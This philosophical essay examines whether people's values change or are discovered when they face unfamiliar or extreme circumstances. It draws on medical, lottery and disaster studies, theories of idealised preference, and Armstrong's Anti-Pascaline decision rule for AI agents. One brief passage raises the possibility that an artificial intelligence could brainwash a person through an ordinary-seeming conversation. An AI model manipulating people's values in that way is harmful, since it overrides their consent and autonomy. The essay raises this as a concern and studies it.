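Terri Fried and colleagues came closer than most to observing this by following 226 people aged 60 or over who had advanced cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their results seem to conflict. *Changes in Older Persons' Preferences Regarding Treatment Outcomes Over Time* (Fried, Byers and colleagues, 2006) found that people who became less able to manage daily tasks grew more willing to accept a treatment that would leave them disabled. But *Changes in Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment Among Older Persons with Advanced Illness* (Fried, Van Ness and colleagues, 2007) found that, as people's health declined, they became slightly less willing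 to go through very burdensome treatment, or to risk severe disability, to avoid death.

Both results can be true of the same person. She may find that needing help to dress is more bearable than she had feared, and also that she has had enough of hospitals. She would then have overestimated how bad disability would be and underestimated how bad treatment would be. So even if people learn something from illness, they need not all come to want more treatment, or all come to want less.

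Some wishes change more than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail people, with a median age of 84, who had recently needed urgent medical care. They rated the importance of six aims three times over 24 weeks. Ratings of five aims, such as staying comfortable and remaining independent, were stable in at least 80% of cases, but ratings of living longer were stable in only 61%. The study was small, starting with 82 people, but it fits Armstrong's contrast quite well, because participants were surer about comfort, which they had wanted all their lives, than about how much longer to live.

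People's preferences can change while their values stay the same. Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021), in *Same, same, but different?*, asked older people in Sweden twice what would matter most to them at the end of life, and why. Some made the same choice for new reasons, and others made a different choice for the same reasons. A researcher who recorded only the choices would have missed the new reasons and might have mistaken the new choices for a change in values.

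People can also change their answers without learning anything about illness. Sharman (2011), in *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions*, put people in a good or bad mood and asked whether they would want treatments such as tube feeding in a coma, then repeated the exercise four weeks later. Participants in a bad mood at the second session changed more of their decisions and misremembered more of their earlier ones, though none had been in a coma in between. Murali and colleagues mention a study in which dying patients were asked about their will to live every 12 hours, and it rose and fell with their health and emotions. Someone whose wishes change within a day has an unstable preference, but she hasn't discovered that her old values were wrong.

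### Dialysis, paralysis and lottery prizes

The evidence for wrong forecasts is stronger. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) studied 49 people on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood after the kidneys fail. For a week, these patients and 49 healthy people carried handheld computers that prompted them at random times to rate their mood. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, but healthy people predicted that they would be much less happy on dialysis.

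The forecasts and the experience of dialysis came from different people. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2008) avoided this problem in *Mispredicting and Misremembering* by asking patients with kidney failure to predict how good their lives would be after a transplant, then asking the same patients how good their lives were after the operation. Their lives had improved, but less than they had predicted. They also remembered life before the transplant as worse than they had described it at the time, which could have hidden the mistake from them.

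Healthy people are right to expect that dialysis would make their lives worse, though they may overestimate by how much. *Flourishing and its influencing factors among maintenance hemodialysis patients in Shanghai, China* reports an average score of 6.28 out of 10 on a measure of how well people's lives are going, compared with a typical score above 7 in the general population. *Knowledge, attitude, and practice of patients receiving maintenance hemodialysis* reports that 58% of patients in Nanjing agreed that dialysis made them feel helpless, although 83% thought they could live a normal life if they kept to their treatment.

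Patients may misjudge worse states in the same way. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a review, found that most patients would accept resuscitation, a ventilator or continued dialysis in their present condition. Fewer said they would accept such treatment if they were terminally ill or dependent on others. Their present condition might have looked just as unacceptable ten years earlier. But terminal illness really is worse than chronic illness, so these answers don't show how much of the difference is a forecasting error.

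Locked-in syndrome is closer to an extreme case because it is so unlike ordinary life. Brainstem damage paralyses almost the whole body but leaves the person conscious, often able to communicate only by moving her eyes. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) note in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* that patients report a better quality of life than their relatives and carers assume.

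*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 people with the condition. 72% said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21% spent most of the day on activities that mattered to them, 58% would not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and 7% wanted euthanasia. If everyone answered both questions, at least 30% said they were happy but would not want resuscitation. So a relative who expected such a patient to be unhappy, and then learned otherwise, could still be wrong about whether the patient wanted to be resuscitated.

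People with locked-in syndrome can stay happy for years. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013. Quality of life had stayed the same or improved for nearly three-quarters of them. The severity of their disability in 2007 did not predict how they rated their lives in 2013.

Both surveys leave out the people most likely to give a bleaker picture, including those who had died, refused a ventilator or felt too wretched to fill in a questionnaire. The 65 respondents came from a group of 168 members of a French patients' association whom the researchers had invited. Healthy people's guesses about the condition are too gloomy, at least for the patients who answered. But nobody asked those patients before their paralysis what they expected such a life to be like, so we don't know how many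 changed their minds about it.

Studies of lottery winners test forecasts about good fortune. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman and colleagues interviewed 22 winners of large prizes, 22 people who had won nothing and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the others, although many writers have cited these figures as proof that people adapt to anything. The samples were small, and Brickman and colleagues interviewed people only after the event.

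Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, had a much better comparison. They surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared large winners with players who had the same chance of winning. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference had not faded after more than a decade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. Someone who expected a prize to make her more satisfied with her life would have been right, but she would probably have been disappointed if she also expected to feel cheerful every morning.

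Neither study asked winners about their moral values. Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald (2014) came closer in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, which compared the same British people before and after they won money. Winners became less egalitarian and more likely to support a right-wing party, and those who had won more shifted further. Few had won a fortune, and these were average shifts, so they don't show that most winners changed. But views about how equal a society should be are moral views, and winning seems to have changed some of them. It is harder to say whether the winners had learned something or had merely come to favour their own interests.

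### Earthquakes, wars and a pandemic

A disaster is a better model of finding oneself in a different world than an illness or a lottery prize, because it also changes the lives of everyone around the person. Chie Hanaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Do Risk Preferences Change?*, used Japanese surveys that asked the same people about a hypothetical lottery before and after the 2011 earthquake. Men who had been through stronger shaking became more willing to take risks, and the difference was about as large five years later. They also gambled more, so the change went beyond their hypothetical choices.

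The men's attitude to risk had changed, which counts as a change in preferences but doesn't show that they had changed their minds about what was good or bad. The change may matter for gambles like the one Pascal's mugger offers, because someone could settle on an attitude to risk in a quiet year and have a different one after a disaster.

Evidence from war is more directly about how people treat one another. *Violent Conflict and Behavior* (Maarten Voors and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments with people in rural Burundi after its civil war. Those exposed to more violence were more generous to their neighbours, took more risks and were less patient. But the researchers had no measurements from before the war. They argued that the violence had struck communities more or less at random, but people who had died or fled could not take part, and they may have differed from those who stayed.

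In *On the Stability of Risk and Time Preferences amid the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Andreas Drichoutis and Rodolfo Nayga (2022) compared the choices that students in Athens made for real money before and during the first wave. The students' attitudes to risk and to waiting for a reward hardly changed. Students had less to fear from the virus than most people, so this is a mild test.

Ella Daniel and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times*, measured Australians' values in the years before the pandemic and twice during 2020. On average, security, conformity and tradition became more important to them, and novelty and independence less so. This is the clearest example of people's stated values changing after their circumstances did, but the changes were in emphasis. Someone who thinks more about safety during an epidemic may always have valued it but had less reason to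 think about it before. Researchers would also need to find out whether people wanted to return to their old priorities once the danger had passed.

### Learning about rare events

Experience also affects how people treat small chances. People who read a description of the odds tend to give rare events too much weight, as Kahneman and Tversky found, but people who learn the odds from experience tend to give rare events too little. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap.

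*Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* gives the example of a choice between £1 for certain and a 10% chance of £10. Most people who read this description choose the gamble, but most people who learn about the options by trying them and seeing what each one pays choose the sure £1.

*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes the usual experiment, in which a participant sees two buttons on a screen. Each click produces a random payoff from a set she can't see. In one version, she may click as often as she likes before making a single choice that counts. In another, every click counts, so she has to learn about the buttons while earning from them.

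*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned about it by sampling freely. One problem offered 3 points for certain or a 10% chance of 32. Of those who read the odds, 48% took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who sampled. The samplers typically made only about 15 draws across both options. Someone who draws seven times from an option that pays out one time in ten has a 48% chance of never seeing the prize.

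Dirk Wulff and colleagues (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*. They confirmed the gap and found that small samples were its largest cause. Some of it remained even when the samples matched the true odds almost exactly, so bad luck in sampling can't explain all of it. The size of the gap also depended on the problem, such as whether one option was safe. *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* mentions that the gap may also arise because people give more weight to recent events, and a rare event usually hasn't happened recently.

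The 32 points were worth the same to both groups, so these participants had not changed their values. The groups had learned different things about the odds, or had used what they learned differently. So someone who lives with a risk and stops worrying about it may still care just as much about what could go wrong.

People learn almost nothing about extremely small chances from experience. A woman who samples a one-in-a-million gamble a thousand times has a 99.9% chance of seeing it fail every time. She might reasonably feel that such gambles never succeed, and she would feel the same if the true chance were one in a googolplex or exactly zero. If she had read the odds, she might have given the small chance too much weight, but experience could lead her to ignore a risk that mattered.

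### Whether most people would want to revise

The evidence supports Armstrong's prediction about forecasts much better than his prediction about values. Healthy people misjudge life on dialysis, and patients misjudge life after a transplant. We can reasonably expect larger mistakes about stranger lives, such as life in a world of willing slaves, because nobody can visit the people living them or talk to their families. But the only support for "most people would revise" comes from some of the studies that count every change over repeated interviews. When people change their wishes, the cause is often mood, pain or a misunderstanding of their prognosis, and they may change back.

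Dropouts make this conclusion less secure. A person who hated her new life may have refused treatment and died before the second interview, or not returned the questionnaire. If a third of participants drop out and all of them would have revised their wishes, a 30% revision rate among the rest means that 53% of the original group would have revised. Dropouts can also bias the result in the other direction, since people who change their minds about refusing treatment may live longer and be easier to find.

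Adaptation also makes the wager harder to win, because people can get used to a world that surprised them and come to like it. Armstrong expected people to be surprised by the worlds they had chosen and then to want different values. But suppose someone fixes her values in favour of a world where nobody ever works, and finds its first year dull. Ten years later, she may enjoy it and be glad she chose it. Her forecast was wrong, but she has no wish to revise her values. No survey can settle whether her later satisfaction should count for more than her first-year doubts, because that is a moral question.

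Nearly all of this evidence is about people's own lives, whereas the hardest extreme cases involve other people's. A patient on a ventilator knows a great deal about the situation her advance directive was written to cover. But someone who loves her own life in a population of a trillion may be no better able than before to judge whether the world should contain so many others.

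## Whether values change or are found out

Armstrong's critic thought it nonsensical to say that people would want to change their values. No survey of patients or lottery winners can settle this complaint, because it is about logic. To want different values, a person has to judge that they would be better, and she has only her own values to judge them by. The critic didn't spell out the reasoning, but it probably runs like this:

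1. Someone who wants to change her values judges that other values would be better.
2. She makes this judgement by her own values.
3. So she already cares about something that the values she wants to change leave out or get wrong.
4. Those values were therefore only a model of what she cares about, and she has found a mistake in it.

The critic's description fits the following case well. Suppose a woman says she values only total happiness, then moves to a world where a vast population lies in warm baths, blissful and idle, and is appalled. If she valued only total happiness, she would have no grounds for complaint, so she must care about something else, such as what people do with their lives.

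This account doesn't fit everyone. Suppose a rich eccentric will pay for a million malaria nets if a pianist takes a pill that makes her care less about music. She loves music but cares more about the children the nets would save, so by her own values she should take the pill. She wants to change her values even though she isn't mistaken about what they are. Values can also conflict with desires. A man who enjoys his colleague's failures may wish he didn't. The critic could reply that only the wish is one of his values, but that depends on how we use the word "value".

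The argument also doesn't account for change over time. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will one day inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her. If he wants to revoke the document in middle age, that wish makes sense, because the document reflects ideals he no longer holds.

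Armstrong wrote of people who "fix their values" and would change them "if they could", so he may have had something like this document in mind. His critic treated a utility function as a record of what its owner cares about now. A person can disagree with instructions she wrote ten years ago, but not easily with an accurate record of her present values.

### Three accounts of one change of mind

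In a hypothetical case, Mira keeps her diary in a locked drawer and thinks that a life without secrets would hardly be her own. She joins a future society in which everyone can read everyone else's thoughts and nobody lies or feels lonely. After five years she approves of the arrangement and would not go back.

Perhaps she has discovered a value she already had. She may never have cared about secrets for their own sake, only about avoiding ridicule, and learned this by living where nobody ridicules anyone. Or perhaps her values have changed, and five years of constant company wore away a concern she used to have for privacy itself. A third possibility is that she had no view about privacy among people who never mock or betray each other, because she had never met such people, and she constructed one after she arrived.

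| Account | What she cared about before | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Safety from ridicule, which she mistook for privacy | She had always told her secrets freely to anyone she trusted completely |
| Change | Privacy itself | She had kept secrets even from people she trusted completely |
| Construction | Nothing definite in a case like this | A slightly different first month would have led her to the opposite verdict |

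The critic's rewording, that people would find that their values differ from their simple model, covers only the case where people discover values they already had. If Mira's values changed, her model may have been accurate when she made it. If she constructed an answer, she had no existing value on the question for the model to misdescribe.

Mira's own account is weak evidence, since people often misremember what they used to want. She may say that she has finally learned what matters to her even if her values have changed. Her history with trusted friends is better evidence, but both explanations may be partly true. She might have cared mostly about ridicule and a little about privacy, and then stopped caring about privacy.

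### Whether there is anything to find

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised the possibility that people construct values when asked about them in a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* At one end of the range of views he described, people have an answer ready for any question about their values, so the researcher only has to ask it clearly. At the other, they have ready answers only to the most familiar questions, and have to work out the rest from a few basic values. Fischhoff thought people are more likely to have a settled answer if the question is familiar, affects them personally and has been publicly discussed. Mira's question about life among mind-readers met none of these conditions before she left, and neither does a choice between populations of 10^20 and 10^40.

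*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. The best-known examples are preference reversals. Suppose one lottery ticket has an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4, and another has a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. When people choose between such tickets, most take the likely $4. But when they set the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket, most ask more for the $40 one. Slovic wondered in what sense a preference exists if two reasonable ways of asking about it produce opposite rankings.

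Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler compared this view to a baseball umpire's remark that balls and strikes are nothing until he calls them. Someone who thinks preferences are discovered can answer that one of the methods distorts a preference that is already there. This is plausible for the tickets, because asking about price draws attention to the size of the prize. So preference reversals don't prove that people had no preference beforehand, but they make it harder to say what the preference was.

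Armstrong treated values as constructed when he told his critic that people have no utilities and must choose which to adopt. On this view, someone can find out that she dislikes the world her utility function ranks highest, but not that the function was wrong about her utilities, because she had none before she chose it. The desires and moral sentiments people start with still limit what they can choose. Mira, for example, could not honestly adopt a utility function that treats loneliness as the greatest good.

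Construction also makes it harder to say what a mistake would be. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks ethics is a way of deciding what to do, and compares the usual picture, for people who don't believe in objective moral truth, to making a map with no territory. He illustrates the problem with three claims:

- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
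- There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

When moral claims conflict, someone who believes in moral facts can say that at least one of them must be false. People who think they are discovering their own values can also explain why the conflict matters, because a contradictory account of those values can't be correct. It is less clear why someone who is making up her values should care. She might simply like consistency, or worry that inconsistent people lose money in circular trades, but Carlsmith finds both answers inadequate.

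### What a fully informed self would want

Some philosophers have proposed a standard by which Mira's earlier and later verdicts could both be mistaken. In Peter Railton's version, quoted in Loeb (1995), a person's good consists in "what he would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his situation and made no errors of reasoning.

*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) reconstructs Railton's theory using his example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would make him better, and would want his sick self to want them. On this theory, clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, even if he doesn't want them.

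Murphy (1999) points out that Henry Sidgwick and Richard Brandt, who held similar theories, asked only what the informed person would want, while Railton asked what that person would want their uninformed self to want. The difference matters because the two selves have different needs. A woman who knows everything has no use for an encyclopedia, but she might want her ignorant self to read one.

In his 1989 symposium paper *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis applied a similar idea to values in general. He argued that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which include imagining as fully as possible what it would be like. For Lewis, valuing something meant wanting to want it, so the man who wishes he didn't enjoy his colleague's failures doesn't value them. This account lets the critic count some apparent changes in people's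 values as discoveries. If Mira would have valued life among the mind-readers had she imagined it fully, then it was already a value for her, even while the thought of it repelled her.

But a full-information account has to explain how the informed self gets her information. David Sobel examined the possibilities in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). If Mira only reads a report about each life she might lead, she will miss what can be learned only by living it. If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, her memories will change what the later ones are like. For example, someone who has lived in a modern city can't find out what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community knowing nothing else. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she will have to make sense of many incompatible outlooks at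 once, which may impair her judgement.

The problem is especially clear with mind-reading. Mira can know what it is like never to have had a private thought only if she doesn't remember having one, but she must remember both lives to compare them. So a single mind may be unable to hold all the information she needs for the comparison.

The order of Mira's experiences may also affect her verdict. She might love the mind-readers if she reached them after a lonely life, but find them unbearable after a crowded one. She would have lived the same ten lives either way, so we can't use the requirement of full information to decide which verdict to believe.

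Rosati (1995) objects that the informed self may have no authority over the actual one. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she starts from the idea that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. Becoming fully informed would change Mira so much that the resulting adviser might care about quite different things, and Mira could reasonably ask why she should obey this adviser. The adviser might even see Mira's ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, a possibility Sobel also raised.

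Rosati adds that a person's ideals can conflict with her present motives, so a theory that starts from those motives can't properly address what kind of person she should be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can count her ideals among her motives. If Mira wants to be self-reliant but depends on her friends for everything, her adviser should start from both her ideal and her dependence. This answers the objection about ideals, but doesn't show that a person's ideals would survive as she learned everything else.

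Zhuang illustrates a similar problem with David, who is miserable and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose David feels nothing for music now but would love it if he were fully informed. It would be odd to say that going to the festival tonight would be good for him. We could look only at what he already enjoys, but then his good would depend on the attitudes that the theory was meant to correct. Railton's partial answer is that the informed David is advising a man who would be bored, and may want him to stay in. But if a few boring evenings would turn David into a music lover, the informed David has to decide whether that change is worth making, and his own love of music may affect his decision.

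Theories on which people's attitudes create value also need to explain why information should matter so much. The philosopher David Enoch uses the analogy of a watch. We keep its battery charged because we want it to match the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined what time it was, any reading would be right and a flat battery would do no harm. Sobel answers that information lets people respond to the thing itself instead of a false picture of it. For example, someone who wants gin does not want the glass in front of her if it contains petrol.

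This answer justifies correcting her beliefs about the glass. It does less to justify the other improvements philosophers like to make to the ideal self, such as greater empathy, a calm mood or a preference for consistency. Carlsmith notes that choosing these qualities already involves judgements about what is valuable.

### When reflection has no single result

Carlsmith imagines meeting a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces in complex patterns off tiny machines. It admits the patterns are probably not conscious, but says they are a bit like happiness. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and the being tells him this would be a terrible mistake. It may see something precious that he can't, or it may just have become an alien, and he doubts there is always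 an answer as to which is true.

A person could try to settle the matter by choosing how she wants to reflect. But she may be as torn about methods of reflection as about everything else, and she may choose a bad one. If she instead relies on the method her ideal self would choose, she must first know which self is ideal. A committee would have the same problem if it tried to use the best voting system to choose the best voting system.

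In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor calls a person's values "under-defined" if no amount of information about her would let us identify them uniquely. He imagines a comfortable retreat where someone can think for as long as she likes, consult a superintelligent adviser and run experiments on simulated copies of herself. She could find out, for example, what she would have valued if she had read Parfit or Peter Singer after Less Wrong instead of before.

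Suppose Mira goes through this process 1,000 times, setting it up slightly differently each time. Her values on this question are fairly well defined if she approves of the mind-readers 990 times, but not if she approves 520 times and disapproves 480 times. In the second case, she could adopt the more common answer, but that would be a new decision about how to choose her values that the results don't require.

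The differences in the setup are hard to avoid. She has to decide whether to bring friends, whose values may influence hers, or spend years alone and risk becoming bored and lonely. Gloor also notes that the outside world is paused during such a retreat. Nobody there is poor or in danger, so someone who would have devoted her life to an urgent cause might treat morality more like a novel she had always wanted to write.

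Gloor concludes that people often have to form convictions actively instead of waiting for reflection to reveal them. He compares morality to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter can both be fit, and an athlete can train for the marathon while knowing that others would reasonably choose the sprint. But he thinks people can leave some values under-defined, especially when a more definite view wouldn't change what they do.

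Nobody has run this process, so we don't know how often people's values are under-defined in this sense. Carlsmith allows that many different procedures might agree in the end, and thinks hardly any would lead him to devote himself to eating bricks. A person's values could therefore rule out most strange worlds and still not rank the ones that remain. Such a gap would be deeper than any we can find by asking people about dust specks, because more time and information might not fill it.

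### Choosing to become someone else

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that people have to make before such reflection is possible. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it and also changes what she cares about. Her real-life example is having a first child.

Paul imagines that you are offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say that they love their new lives but can't explain them to a human. You don't know what being a vampire is like, and becoming one would change your preferences. Your friends' satisfaction is poor evidence that you should join them, because becoming a vampire may make people like being vampires. Paul argues that you can't make this choice rationally in the usual way, by working out how good each life would be for you. You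 could still choose to become a vampire to discover what that life is like and who you would become.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a way of making such choices within expected utility theory. A person can estimate how her present and future selves would value each option, using what others tell her, and take a weighted average of those values. Suppose Mira rates life among the mind-readers at −40 compared with staying at home, and expects that her later self would rate it at +60. If she gives both selves equal weight, the average is +10 and she should go. If she gives her present self twice as much weight, the average is about −7 and she should stay.

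The calculation clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because Mira still has to choose the weights. She also has to assume that both selves use the same scale. If her later self uses bigger numbers only because the mind-readers have made her more enthusiastic about everything, the +60 may exaggerate how much better her life has become.

### Whose approval counts

Mira's later approval would be worth little if the mind-readers could produce it in anyone by rearranging that person's brain. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, makes a related point about conversation. Most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute talk between people who disagree, but think it wrong to brainwash someone into perfect obedience. No human can brainwash someone through such a talk, but he suspects that an artificial intelligence might be able to. If so, a person's willingness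 to talk would not show that she accepted what the talk would do to her.

This problem can arise without deception. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and that she would be glad to have read it. She can predict her later approval perfectly and still regard it as a reason not to read the novel.

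One possible test is whether the same method could have led her to approve of anything at all. A drug that makes people love whatever they see next would fail this test. Growing up in a town would fail it too, since children become attached to whichever town they grow up in, yet few people think this is a reason to stop loving their home.

Smith (1989), in the same symposium as Lewis, explains why such love doesn't seem like a mistake. The people who defended Leningrad in the Second World War could list what they loved about it. Asked why they cared about those things rather than things about Berlin, they could only answer that they had grown up in Leningrad. That was enough, because a Berliner who loved Berlin made no mistake either. But people who fight for justice usually think that it deserves their devotion, and try to give reasons that would persuade others.

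Smith's distinction applies to Mira. If she can say only that she has lived among the mind-readers for five years and loves them, her approval is like the love of Leningrad. It is a good reason to let her stay, but it doesn't show that she was wrong about privacy before she left. If she says secrets mostly helped people exploit each other, outsiders can examine that reason. The mind-readers may also have influenced which reasons she finds convincing, so the people who examine her argument should include some who have never lived among them.

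Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagreed about a harder case, in which the earlier and later selves can't discuss their views. A medical student had described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease, as one of the happiest people he knew. She enjoyed painting, peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and mystery novels, although she seemed to open the books at random. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin supposes that Margo, while still healthy, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has an illness doctors could easily cure.

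Dworkin would follow the document. He distinguishes people's interest in enjoying their experiences from their "critical interests", which concern what makes their lives good as a whole. Margo still enjoys her days, but she can no longer form a view about what would make her life good. Dworkin thinks her earlier view therefore keeps its authority. She has not changed her mind about the document, because she can no longer reconsider it.

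Dresser replied in a 1995 article that doctors should give more weight to the woman as she is now. Many people don't plan their lives as a whole in the way Dworkin assumes, and healthy people who sign such documents may know little about what dementia would be like for them. Margo might have signed hers because she expected to be miserable, and she hasn't been. Dresser also questioned whether someone so changed is the same person in the sense that matters. If she isn't, the document lets one person refuse treatment on behalf of another.

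The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between them. She argued that many patients with Alzheimer's can still value things, such as being useful to others, even after they have lost the ability to see their lives as a whole. She thought doctors should find out what a patient still values before deciding that only the patient's earlier values count.

Dresser's point about ignorance is strong if Margo refused treatment only to avoid misery, because treating her would then serve the document's purpose better than following it would. But suppose Margo had expected to be happy and refused treatment anyway, because she did not want her life to end in a state she considered undignified. Her present happiness would not show that she had made a mistake. Doctors would then have to choose between her earlier ideal and her present good, and learning more about dementia would not settle that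 choice.

Dworkin's reason for overriding the later self doesn't apply to Mira, who remembers why she valued privacy and can explain why she no longer does. It would apply if the mind-readers had made her happy by destroying her ability to think about leaving. The altruist who reads the egoist's novel and Parfit's Russian, whose ideals fade, also keep all their abilities, so asking whether they can still reconsider will not show whether they have learned something or merely changed.

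The Russian's case also involves the peasants, who need the land whether or not he still wants to give it away. For their sake, his wife could refuse to let him revoke the document even if she hasn't decided whether the young socialist or the middle-aged landowner is her real husband.

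## Rules that limit a simple model of values in extreme cases

Parfit's young Russian feared the values he would have later, but a person can also distrust part of what she values now. She might find "maximise total happiness" a good guide to ordinary choices but doubt it in extreme cases. She could look for a better principle, or she could keep this one and limit it where it is least reliable, using rules like Armstrong's. One of his rules limits the influence of very improbable outcomes, and another counts against very strange situations. Armstrong designed both for artificial intelligence, but people could follow them too.

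### The Anti-Pascaline agent

Armstrong called the first rule an unprincipled approach to problems like Pascal's wager. He thought large utilities cause trouble mainly when they come with tiny probabilities, so he left the utility function alone and limited only what a policy is unlikely to achieve. A policy here is a complete plan for what to do in every situation that might arise. The agent in *Anti-Pascaline agent* makes a single choice among policies, using a small probability ε (epsilon):

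1. For each policy, it works out how likely each level of utility is.
2. It finds the lowest level that the policy has at most a probability ε of exceeding, and counts anything better as only that good.
3. It finds the highest level that the policy has at most a probability ε of falling below, and counts anything worse as only that bad.
4. It averages the capped utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and adopts the policy with the highest average.

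Armstrong's approach is close to the tail discounting that Beckstead and Thomas describe, except that the agent counts the extremes at a reduced value instead of ignoring them.

He illustrates the design with coupons that each cost ε² and pay one unit of utility with some probability. Suppose ε is 1%, so a coupon costs 0.0001, and there is a 50% chance that a seller will offer the agent a coupon that pays with probability 1.5%. The policy of buying it has a 0.5 × 1.5% = 0.75% chance of winning. Because this is less than 1%, the agent caps the policy's utility at zero and counts a win as no better than never meeting the seller. Only the price still counts, so the agent adopts the policy of declining.

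The agent keeps to this policy even if the seller turns up. By then the chance of winning is 1.5%, and the coupon's expected value is 150 times its price. An agent that judged the offer in isolation would buy, because 1.5% is more than 1%.

| What the seller may offer | Chance of any prize if the agent always buys | Agent that chooses a whole policy | Agent that judges each offer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
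| One 0.75% coupon | 0.75% | Declines | Declines |
| One 1.5% coupon | 1.5% | Buys | Buys |
| Two 0.75% coupons, one after the other | About 1.5% | Buys both | Declines both |
| A 1.5% coupon, but only with 50% probability | 0.75% | Declines | Buys |
| Either a 0.75% coupon or a 1.5% coupon that pays double, with equal probability | 1.125% | Buys whichever comes | Buys only the double one |

The agent would refuse a 0.75% coupon in the first case but buys it in the last, just because the seller might have offered something else.

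Armstrong also considers an agent that sends out short-sighted delegates who judge each offer alone. The ε it should give them depends on the offers they will meet, so it won't always give them a lower ε than its own and gradually abandon the rule, as we might expect. If a seller will offer the 0.75% coupon twice, the agent should set their ε below 0.75%, and if he will offer the 1.5% coupon only half the time, it should set their ε above 1.5%.

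### Whether the cap is just a lower utility

Armstrong's first critic thought the design was a roundabout way of changing the utility function. For example, suppose an agent can pay 1 for a 0.5% chance of a prize with a utility of 400. The bet has an expected value of 2, but the agent declines it because 0.5% is less than ε. In the critic's view, someone who declines this bet values the prize at no more than 200, so if her utility function gives it 400, she should correct the function.

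Armstrong replied that a fixed bound on utility would be arbitrary, whereas his agent's bound depends on what a policy is unlikely to achieve. But the choice of ε is also arbitrary, since he gives no reason to prefer 1% to 0.1%. Still, ε may be easier to choose than a fixed bound, because most people have some idea of which everyday risks they ignore, while Ben can't say whether his concern for lives levels off at a billion or a trillion.

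He could have given the stronger reply that the agent hasn't simply given the prize a lower utility, because no single utility explains all its choices. Buying the 1.5% coupon when the offer is certain means the prize is worth more than 0.0001/0.015, or about 0.0067. Declining it when the offer is only 50% likely means the prize is worth less than that, because the uncertainty halves both the chance of paying and the chance of winning.

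But this reply violates the independence axiom. The agent prefers the coupon to nothing, yet changes its mind when both options carry the same added chance of getting nothing. A person who follows the rule has to explain why the possibility that the seller might not have come is a reason to refuse the bet.

The critic also suspected that the design was a way of getting intransitive preferences. Armstrong correctly denied this. The agent gives each policy one number and picks the highest, so its ranking can't be circular. Choosing a whole policy also protects it from the exploitation Kosonen describes, in which a sequence of deals ends in a certain loss, because the policy of taking all those deals has a lower average than the policy of declining them all.

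Armstrong and his critic disagreed about whom the design was for. Armstrong meant it for people who believe in unbounded utility and would like to refute the mugger but can't, if only because muggers will seek out anyone with a reputation for paying. The critic answered that nobody pays muggers in reality, whatever their philosophy, so nobody has that reputation. He added that people who really had unbounded utility would be horrified to pass up massive gains just because they were improbable.

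I think the second point is right about someone whose preferences are settled. But someone whose preferences conflict might be horrified both by passing up the gains and by handing over her wallet. The cap lets her act without deciding which reaction was mistaken.

### Small risks that add up

Another commenter imagined a self-driving car that ignores every risk below one in 10,000. The car would often overtake into oncoming traffic, and it would have a horrific accident after about 10,000 such manoeuvres, perhaps only a few years of driving. If each manoeuvre carries a crash risk just below that threshold, the chance of at least one crash in 10,000 manoeuvres is about 63%.

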